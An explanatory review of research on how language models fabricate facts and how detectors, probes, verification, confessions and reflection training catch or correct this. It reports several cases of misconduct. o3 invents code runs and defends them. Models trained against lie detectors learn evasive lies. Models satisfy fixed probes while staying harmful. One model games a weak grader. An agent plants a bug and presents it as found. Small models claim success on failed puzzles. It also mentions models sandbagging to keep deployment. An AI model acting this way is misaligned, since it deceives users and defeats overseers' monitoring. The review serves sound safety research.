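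*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 6% to 26% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, depending on the agent. This measure also includes ordinary mistakes, which may partly explain why the rate for declared errors is higher than in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. In a controlled comparison that changed only what the tool returned, the agents fabricated in 16.0% of runs after a message that the data were unavailable, 19.8% after an empty result and 35.2% after a partial one.

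Incomplete results were among the safest failures in the first study and the most dangerous in the second, probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the text off before the requested value, so its absence was visible. The partial results of Kaynar and colleagues looked complete. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent added them correctly but reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750.

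Instructing the model never to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but not after partial results, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Kaynar and colleagues also added a second model and a program that compared answers with the tools' outputs. Together these reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% after partial results, where the answer usually matched what the tool had returned. A better remedy for partial results is to change the tool so that it reports, for example, "20 of 40 rows returned". A model or a checking program could then find the gap in the text.

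### When the text is false

A document can pass a sufficiency check and still be wrong. Joren and colleagues count a text with a wrong answer as sufficient, because the true answer is unknown when the system is in use. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and found that instructing small models to abstain did not protect them from being misled.

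If the shop had shortened its refund period to 14 days but left the old policy online, the check would find every required fact once the customer gave the purchase date. The assistant would then state a deadline 16 days too late, and the customer would miss the real one. This would not be a fabrication, since the model had evidence for its answer. To catch the error, the system would have to look for a newer version of the policy or compare the document with a second source.

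## Can an outside confidence signal stop a fabrication in progress?

An outside confidence signal can stop many fabrications, but the detectors researchers have tried also stop many correct answers. In one experiment, a detector attached to Llama-3.3-70B stopped about 83% of the model's wrong answers to short factual questions and about 55% of its right ones.

### What a system can do with a warning

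The program that runs a model can act on a signal that doesn't appear in the model's output. This is useful because models are poor at reporting their own fabrications in long texts. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence from their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training them for this task barely helped.

Suppose a detector gives a high score when a model writes that Orla Tenniswood, the made-up botanist, was born in Kendal. The program could respond in five ways.

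| Action | What the user sees | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The text ends at the doubtful claim | The rest of a good answer |
| Abstain | "I don't know where she was born" | A correct answer |
| Retrieve | An answer based on documents, if a search finds any | An unnecessary search |
| Resample | A different answer with a lower score | Extra computing, and perhaps a worse answer |
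| Mark | "Kendal", highlighted as doubtful | The reader's time |

Even a warning just after the first wrong word can prevent further errors, because unsupported words come in runs. In the document-based answers Itkin studied, 90% of the words that followed an unsupported word were also unsupported, compared with 0.6% of those that followed a supported one. This difference is partly because annotators marked whole phrases.

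Preventing a fabrication may also be easier than reversing it. Itkin cites experiments in which Akarlar copied activations between runs of a model. Copying activations from a fabricating run spoiled a correct continuation 87.5% of the time, but copying them from a correct run repaired a fabricated one only 33.3% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Some outside signals need no access to activations. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024 as a way to detect fabrications. It measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning:

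1. Sample. The program asks the question several times and lets the model draw its words at random.
2. Group. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in Kendal" and "Kendal was her birthplace" belong together. "She was born in England" follows from both but implies neither, so it starts a new group.
3. Compute the entropy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, gives the formula for K answers in M groups, where |C| is the number of answers in a group:

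$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}$$

If five of ten answers name Kendal, three name Keswick and two name Penrith, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and they sum to about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten answers that all name Kendal in different words give 0, whereas a method that compared wordings would count them as ten different answers.

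Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 even if all of them are false, so a model that always says Barack Obama was born in Chicago would score 0. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent, although *HalluScan* treats it as a sign of factual grounding.

The method can also raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. They also point out that such a measure scores the question rather than any particular answer. If Keswick were correct in the example above, the three right answers would get the same score as the seven wrong ones.

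Semantic entropy is also slow. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one answer. To use it on long texts, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off before each name and had the model write ten short continuations each time. An answer with 50 names would need 500 continuations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the samples with prior assumptions.

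### Estimating the entropy in one pass

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) limits repeated sampling to training, when the researchers sample answers, compute their semantic entropy and fit a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations. After training, the probe needs only the activations from a single run. It can use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model answers.

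Training such a probe doesn't require anyone to label answers as right or wrong, because the target is computed from the sampled answers. But the probe learns to predict disagreement among those answers, so it should miss the same consistent errors as semantic entropy. According to Obeso and colleagues, it is also somewhat less accurate than the sampling method it approximates.

Probes trained on labelled errors usually do better than semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, Obeso and colleagues found almost no difference on trivia questions (0.92 for the linear probe and 0.91 for semantic entropy) or mathematics problems (0.85 for both). For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe scored 0.14 higher on trivia and 0.07 higher on mathematics. Both methods' trivia scores are probably too high, because the researchers left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the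 time.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found a much larger gap in models that store their numbers at reduced precision to save memory. Probes were right at least 80% of the time on three public benchmarks, while sampling-based methods did little better than guessing. The benchmarks may explain some of the gap. If a benchmark supplies a true and a false answer to the same question, repeated sampling gives both the same score, but a probe can read each answer separately.

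### Stopping or replacing short answers

Obeso and colleagues had five models answer questions from SimpleQA while a probe scored every token. If any score exceeded 0.5, a program stopped the model and replaced the answer with an abstention. The probes used adapters trained to change the model's output as little as possible. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other figures.

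| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

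For every 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave 212 right and 549 wrong answers without the detector, and 96 right and 95 wrong with it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, the detector raises the total from −337 to 1, hardly better than the 0 for never answering. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for users who expect both accuracy and helpfulness. But SimpleQA is unusually hard for these models, and a detector should lose a smaller share of right answers where the model knows more.

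Trying again before giving up saves some answers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues trained a probe that takes activations from all the layers of a model and used it as follows:

1. The model writes its most likely answer, and the probe scores it.
2. If the score is high, the model writes a second answer. In the main experiment it used DoLa, a method that compares the word probabilities of the last layer with those of earlier layers.
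3. The probe scores the second answer, and the system abstains if that score is also high.

Across five models, replacing flagged answers without ever abstaining raised the share of hallucination-free answers by 11.7% on average. It did 4.7% better than using DoLa for every question, because DoLa can make correct answers wrong. With step 3, the system abstained 24.5% less often than one that abstained after the first warning. But the method depends on a good detector. On the most likely answers of Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the five models, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.69, slightly below a simple measure based on token probabilities.

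### Intervening in longer texts

In a long answer, abstaining would throw away many good claims because of one bad one. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a system that instead interrupts Gemma-3-12B at the doubtful claim:

1. One probe locates each checkable claim as the model writes.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is a fabrication. The alarm goes off above 0.7.
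3. In a separate conversation, the program asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. The program inserts the model's response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

The researchers, who work at the company Goodfire, also trained the model to write better retractions and corrections. They generated 32 responses to each alarm and used further probes to choose the best one. The complete system reduced fabrications by 58%. Of every 100 fabrications in the original model's answers, training removed 10, the retractions and corrections removed 13, and another 35 disappeared because the model fabricated less after an interruption.

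Most surprisingly, the interruptions seem to make the model more careful for the rest of the answer, and not mainly by making it say less, since the average number of claims fell only from 63.6 to 59.1. About 85% of the alarms were right, but the probes caught only 56% of the fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both the training and evaluation data, so the system may partly have learned that model's judgements, although the researchers also checked results by hand. Repeated interruptions occasionally made the text incoherent.

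If a score hovers around a single threshold, an intervention can switch on and off at every other word. *HALMES* (2026), a method for models that describe images, uses two thresholds to prevent this. The intervention starts only after the score has exceeded the higher threshold a set number of times, and it ends only after repeated scores below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 would neither start nor stop the intervention.

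For some tasks, a stronger model is far better at judging when to intervene. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) compared ways to find steps in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning that misdescribe an image. On these unfaithful steps, three detectors that used the model's internal signals had F1 scores of 0.09 to 0.25, prompting scored 0.31, and Claude 3.7 scored 0.98. However, the smaller detectors had few examples of unfaithful steps to learn from, and a separate call to a large model takes much more compute than a probe.

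### Why many alarms are false

A detector's alarms become less reliable as fabrications become rarer. Suppose an answer service produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fabrications, and a detector catches 80% of fabrications but also flags 10% of true claims. It raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Only 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are right, and it misses 20 fabrications. In general, the share of flags that are right is

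$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where r is the share of fabrications that the detector catches, f is the share of true claims that it flags, and π is the share of claims that are fabrications. The table applies the same detector to three different sets of 1,000 claims.

| Fabrications | Flags | Flags that are right | Fabrications missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 400 (89%) | 100 |
| 100 | 170 | 80 (47%) | 20 |
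| 10 | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row, so a developer can't use it to spot this problem. When 100 of the 1,000 claims are fabrications, deleting every flagged claim would lower the share of fabrications in the text from 10% to 2.4%, but it would also delete 90 true claims. Searching for evidence on only the flagged claims would take 170 searches instead of 1,000 and need not involve deleting any true claims. The detector may therefore be accurate enough to choose which claims to check but not which to delete.

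Published results show the same effect. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, which use a separate observer model, had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.76 on a test set in which 35% of the answers contained unsupported content. For the two writers whose answers were unsupported about 10% of the time, F1 fell to about 0.40. Itkin's detector had an AUROC of 0.84 but an F1 score of about 0.24, because 5.6% of the words were unsupported. Both studies used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and choosing a threshold for each writer might raise the F1 scores somewhat.

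### Who can use these signals

Developers can read the activations of their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model. Customers of a closed model usually receive only its text, and sometimes token probabilities. They can sample several answers and compute semantic entropy. They can also have a separate open model score the text, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this score measures the second model's uncertainty and is biased if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

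The observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they are trained on labelled answers. They take 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to check an answer before the user sees it. But like Itkin's detector, they work only on finished answers, so they can't interrupt a fabrication while the model is writing it.

A detector that reads a model's activations must also still fit that model. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision, which lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examined fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. After this fine-tuning, detectors based on uncertainty improved in almost every test. Linear probes improved on TriviaQA but got worse on another set of factual questions, even when they were fitted to the fine-tuned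 model.

Training can also invalidate a threshold while leaving the signal intact. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning taught some models to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive. A probe fitted before that training gave derivable problems positive scores. After the training, in ten runs where the models bluffed, underivable problems averaged between 2 and 13, and derivable ones between 22 and 27. The old cutoff of zero would therefore let many underivable problems through. The probe still separated the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so a new cutoff would correct most of these errors.

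*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result that looks worse. In an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training never used the probes. The models may have learned to hide what they know, but the paper offers another explanation. Researchers often fit such probes only on tasks that call for true answers, so a probe may learn to detect the answer the task calls for instead of the true one. On a task that calls for a lie, it would then rank false answers above true ones even if the model still encoded the truth.

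### Training a model against its detector

A developer might also use a detector's score as a training reward. The risk is that the model learns to fool the detector instead of becoming more accurate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with lies that contradict information in the prompt. Their scheme gave 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share d of lies at random, a lie earns on average

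$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

points, which is more than the truth earns only if d is below one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, an average lie would earn 0.29 points, so honesty should pay. Yet 93% of the trained model's responses were lies. It had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the responses were lies.

The training method also affected how often models lied. The evasive models learned by trying many responses and receiving a reward for each. When models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse responses instead, fewer than 25% of their responses were lies at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also prevented most lying, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Evasion was incomplete, since many of the undetected lies still scored higher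 than truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes refitted throughout training. In tests on harmful requests, models quickly learned to satisfy fixed probes while still giving harmful answers, but refitted probes changed the behaviour. When the researchers used refitted probes to train Qwen3-14B to be honest, its score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes still detected dishonesty afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is good evidence that such training need not erase the signal, although the new probes were tested on the same kind of examples they had learned from.

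*Drop the Act* (2026) used a fixed probe to filter out reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. After training, such reasoning was less common, and the probe's AUROC was still 1.000. The perfect score before and after training suggests that this was an easy case for the probe.

The most direct evidence on fabrication comes from Prasad and colleagues, who used probes to score Gemma's retractions and corrections and rewarded it accordingly. The probes ran on activations from an unchanged copy of the original model as it read the new text, so Gemma could not raise its reward by altering its own activations. After training, the probes selected good responses equally well from the original model's activations and the trained model's. But a model could still learn wording that evades probes on an unchanged copy. Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original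 model's activations, and their models still learned to write lies that it missed.

A falling fabrication score can therefore mean that a model has learned more facts, makes fewer claims or uses wording that the detector misses. To tell these apart, developers have to check a sample of the claims against sources not used in training.

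## Can a model correct a fabrication after writing it?

A model can correct some false claims after writing them, mainly those it can check with information it already has. In one experiment, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when researchers asked about each one in a new conversation. But those claims were easy to check, such as one about whether 13 divides 9,677. If a model has no stored information about Orla Tenniswood, it needs an outside source to correct "Kendal" as her birthplace.

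### What a finished sentence makes possible

Once the model has written "Orla Tenniswood was born in Kendal, Westmorland, where her father kept a pharmacy", a program can split the sentence into two claims, that she was born in Kendal and that her father kept a pharmacy there, and look up each one. The program can also ask the model about either claim in a new conversation, without the text that led up to it.

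Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both possibilities:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as "Where was Orla Tenniswood born?"
3. It answers the questions. In the stricter versions it can't see the draft while doing so, and therefore can't copy from it.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

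Dhuliawala and colleagues reported fewer fabrications in lists and biographies. If the model answers "Keswick" in step 3, the mismatch shows that the draft was unreliable but not where she was born, so the model's best option is to remove the claim. Like semantic entropy, the method misses errors that the model makes consistently.

The finished text can also make correction harder. It is part of the input for every later word, and a model trained to continue text tends to stay consistent with it.

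### How one error leads to the next

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this effect snowballing. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds to ChatGPT and GPT-4: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first word and then an explanation. These questions take several steps to work out, so the first word was often wrong. ChatGPT answered 40% of them correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

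The explanation then had to fit the answer. After denying that 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues asked each model about each of its false claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The right answer to these checks was normally "no", so a bias towards "no" could have raised both rates. That bias would not explain why GPT-4 had wrongly answered "yes" to most of the questions about senators and flights.

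Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They got all the senator questions right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers, which are closer to the Tenniswood example. In the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. The effect remained when Chakrabarti left out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, so obscure topics can't account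 for all of it. Hard passages within an answer could still explain some of it, because they place several difficult claims next to each other.

The paper's figures are less alarming than its title, which suggests that larger models are less reliable. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Unsupported claims at the start of an answer | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
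|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | about 28% |

The largest model's answers deteriorate fastest in relative terms, but even at the end they contain far fewer unsupported claims than the smallest model's.

Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty fades soon after the first invented detail. The spread of its next-word probabilities halved within one token. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for later fabrications in a run than for the first, although there were almost four times as many later ones. A system that relies on the model's uncertainty is therefore most likely to work at the first invented detail.

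### A second look without new information

The simplest way to correct a fabrication is to ask the model to review its answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing sometimes made their answers worse. Earlier successes had often depended on a program that compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped the review once they matched.

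A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and a review fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

If the model starts with 80% accuracy, fixes 30% of its errors and makes 10% of its right answers wrong, it gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, for a net loss of 2. A program that could identify the wrong answers could limit the review to those and keep the 6-point gain, but anyone with such a program would have little need for the model.

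A model may fail to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't apply the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, a program writes the statement into the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. The "blind spot" compares how often the model still arrives at the right answer:

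$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in its own text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's text})}$$

A model that corrects 80% of a user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write out their reasoning. It was somewhat smaller for two closed models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

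Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of example answers contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of mind, while the typical answer in collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error required no training and reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. The table shows how often three models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

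| Model | No change | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: R1) | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test measures *f* but not *s*. In ordinary use, adding "Wait" to every answer might make some correct answers wrong.

The blind spot also depends on the model's activations. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations for an error in its own reply and for the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards those for the user's message made two small models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

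The errors in these tests were planted, and the models would seldom have made them themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made in mathematics and factual answers, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is more relevant to fabrication, because a model's natural errors occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak, and the model uses the same knowledge to check them. GPT-4's 87% came from an easier test, in which the researchers had already found the false claim and turned it into a short question.

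Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Newer chat models may also correct themselves better than those of early 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply was started with a mistake, such as a wrong capital city or a preference that didn't fit the person described. The model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time, and otherwise it nearly always corrected the mistake or ended its reply. Ending the reply leaves the mistake uncorrected, though, and wrong capitals are among the easiest errors to recognise.

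### Defending an invented action

Fixing errors while solving a problem is different from admitting them to a user afterwards. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so, and when users questioned the claim, it invented further details to support it. The software that runs such a model removes its written reasoning before the next turn, so when a user asks how it got a result, the model has no record of what it did. Transluce suggested that this may be part of the cause.

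More recent experiments suggest that whether a model admits failure depends partly on chance during training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples that included admissions of failure, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. Feng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

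The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In 9% to 28% of failures, they claimed to have succeeded. Across 19 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, this share ranged from 2% to 59%. Admission rates could vary even when training continued from the same half-trained model. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten such continuations admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. A benchmark that counts only solved puzzles would hardly distinguish these models.

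Feng and colleagues attribute the variation to the lack of any rule about when to admit failure. They tested this with the harmless sentence "Thanks for the question." The sentence's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs when nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should write it. With a marker in the prompt that did, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

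A model may not report its failure even when it is given proof. In the main version of the puzzle, the models had learned to begin their reports with a new paragraph. Inserting the paragraph break made them admit more failures, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make their reporting more consistent. These were small models on tasks where they could check their own arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to invented facts. Still, it suggests that detecting an error and reporting it need separate training.

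### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names anything the model was unsure about. Training rewards the confession for honesty, as scored by a separate model, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

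In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they would not expect a model to also learn to deceive the grader that scores its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while cheating fools the answer's grader 50% of the time. Training on the answer then favours cheating. In the confession, a denial might also fool the grader 50% of the time, but an admission earns more if the grader accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated can easily show how, and the grader can easily verify it.

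In one experiment that supports this argument, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training continued, the grader became worse at detecting broken instructions in the answers. But the model's confessions, which the same grader scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted almost every time it had broken the instruction.

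Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it with an average probability of 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model didn't report must be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations.

Nearly all the missed cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This seriously limits the training's use against fabrication, where a model often has no sign that its answer is wrong. Someone who cheats on a test can give evidence of it, but a model that wrote "Kendal" because a town name was likely to come next may have none, although it could still list the birthplace as uncertain. The grader does not need the true answer, because it rewards the model for giving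 an evidence-backed account of what it believes it did. The training can therefore teach a model to report errors it has already detected, but it gives the model little help in detecting others.

In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, when the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often stated that it had failed an objective, while the untrained version more often said it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Admissions became less frequent on one test, in which models deliberately do badly to avoid losing their chance of deployment. Most of these cases were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not why.

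While writing a confession, the model can use attention to draw on its activations from the original answer, including information it never put into words. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers, which would also test for privileged access. They also warn that a confession may omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

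Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, which could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stay off while the main model answers. It also describes an earlier method more relevant to fabrication, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit hidden goals that researchers had given them. Training a model to admit errors may therefore carry over fairly broadly to other admissions, even if the ability to detect errors does not.

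### Training a reply that nobody asks for

A confession comes after the damage. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading words from a model's activations, tried to influence behaviour earlier. They reasoned that a model thinks with patterns for words it could say, so changing what it would say if someone interrupted it might also change what it does without an interruption. They call the method counterfactual reflection training:

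1. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts work on ten thousand tasks, and a program stops each attempt at a random turn.
2. The program adds a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model writes a reflection, with 20 principles from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude in its prompt.
4. The researchers remove the principles and train the model to write the reflection without them. They do not train it on any of the work that came before the question.

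Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. One test used 27 long records of an agent that had searched for software bugs, found none, and then inserted one itself. Haiku had to continue each record with a short progress report, which a grading model scored from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, mainly because Haiku openly admitted what only a careful reader could have worked out from its earlier reports. In a second test, with 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to mislead the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

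The researchers then removed the patterns for 176 words about ethics and reflection from the model's activations. The trained model's score on the first test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on these patterns. In the role-plays, removing a similar set of patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

The reflections concerned ethical principles rather than the reliability of facts. In the first test, the agent fabricated something deliberately, and the model was shown a record of it doing so. There is no such record when a model invents a birthplace, and Anthropic says simple recall doesn't rely on these patterns, so the method may do little to prevent such errors. Researchers could train reflections such as "I have no basis for this birthplace", but they would have to know which claims really had no basis, because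 otherwise the model could learn to make up doubts too.

### What an outside source adds

If a model doubts its claim about Tenniswood, it needs a source, such as a parish register or a biography, to replace the claim with the right town. Without one, it can only withdraw the claim. A source can also expose an error that the model repeats confidently in every new conversation, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

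Web search seems to improve detection too. With it, Claude caught about 80% of the errors that Obeso and colleagues planted, while Tsui's models, without a source, caught about 4% to 11% of natural errors. Planted errors are easier to catch, and Claude is stronger than most of the models in Tsui's study, so search can account for only part of the difference.

A stronger model can also serve as the outside source. Chakrabarti had one run alongside a weaker model and compared the probabilities that they gave to each possible next token *x*:

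$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{weak}}(x) - \log p_{\text{strong}}(x)$$

If the weaker model gives "Kendal" a probability of 0.06 and the stronger one gives it 0.001, δ is 4.1; it is 0 when both give the same probability. Whenever the disagreement became large, the program lowered the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Chakrabarti reports the best setting for each model, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

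In another version, the program intervened only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the fabrications that would have followed. The first fabrication was still in the text, so a model can return to supported claims without correcting it. But the stronger model's knowledge influenced every adjusted token, so the experiment doesn't show that the weaker model could have recovered alone.

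### When an agent has already acted

A fabrication is easy to correct as long as nobody has relied on it. Correction is harder once the fabrication has led to a decision, as when a shop's AI assistant invents a purchase date, concludes that the refund period is over, and rejects the customer's request.

| When the error comes to light | What someone has to repair |
|---|---|
| Before the program sends the reply | One sentence |
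| After the customer has read it | The sentence, and whatever the customer did because of it |
| After the agent has closed the case | The shop's records as well |
| After the customer has thrown the item away | Possibly nothing can be repaired |

An honest report doesn't undo any of this. In the records of the agent that inserted a bug, an open admission warns the user but leaves the bug in the code until someone removes it. OpenAI likewise says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

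To undo the damage, someone also has to find out exactly what the agent did. The model's own account is unreliable for this, since o3 invented actions and then defended them. The program that runs the agent can instead log every tool call and its result. It can also delay actions that are hard to reverse, such as closing the case, until it has checked the purchase date against the order record. This slows the agent down, but if the date is wrong, the shop only has to correct a draft.
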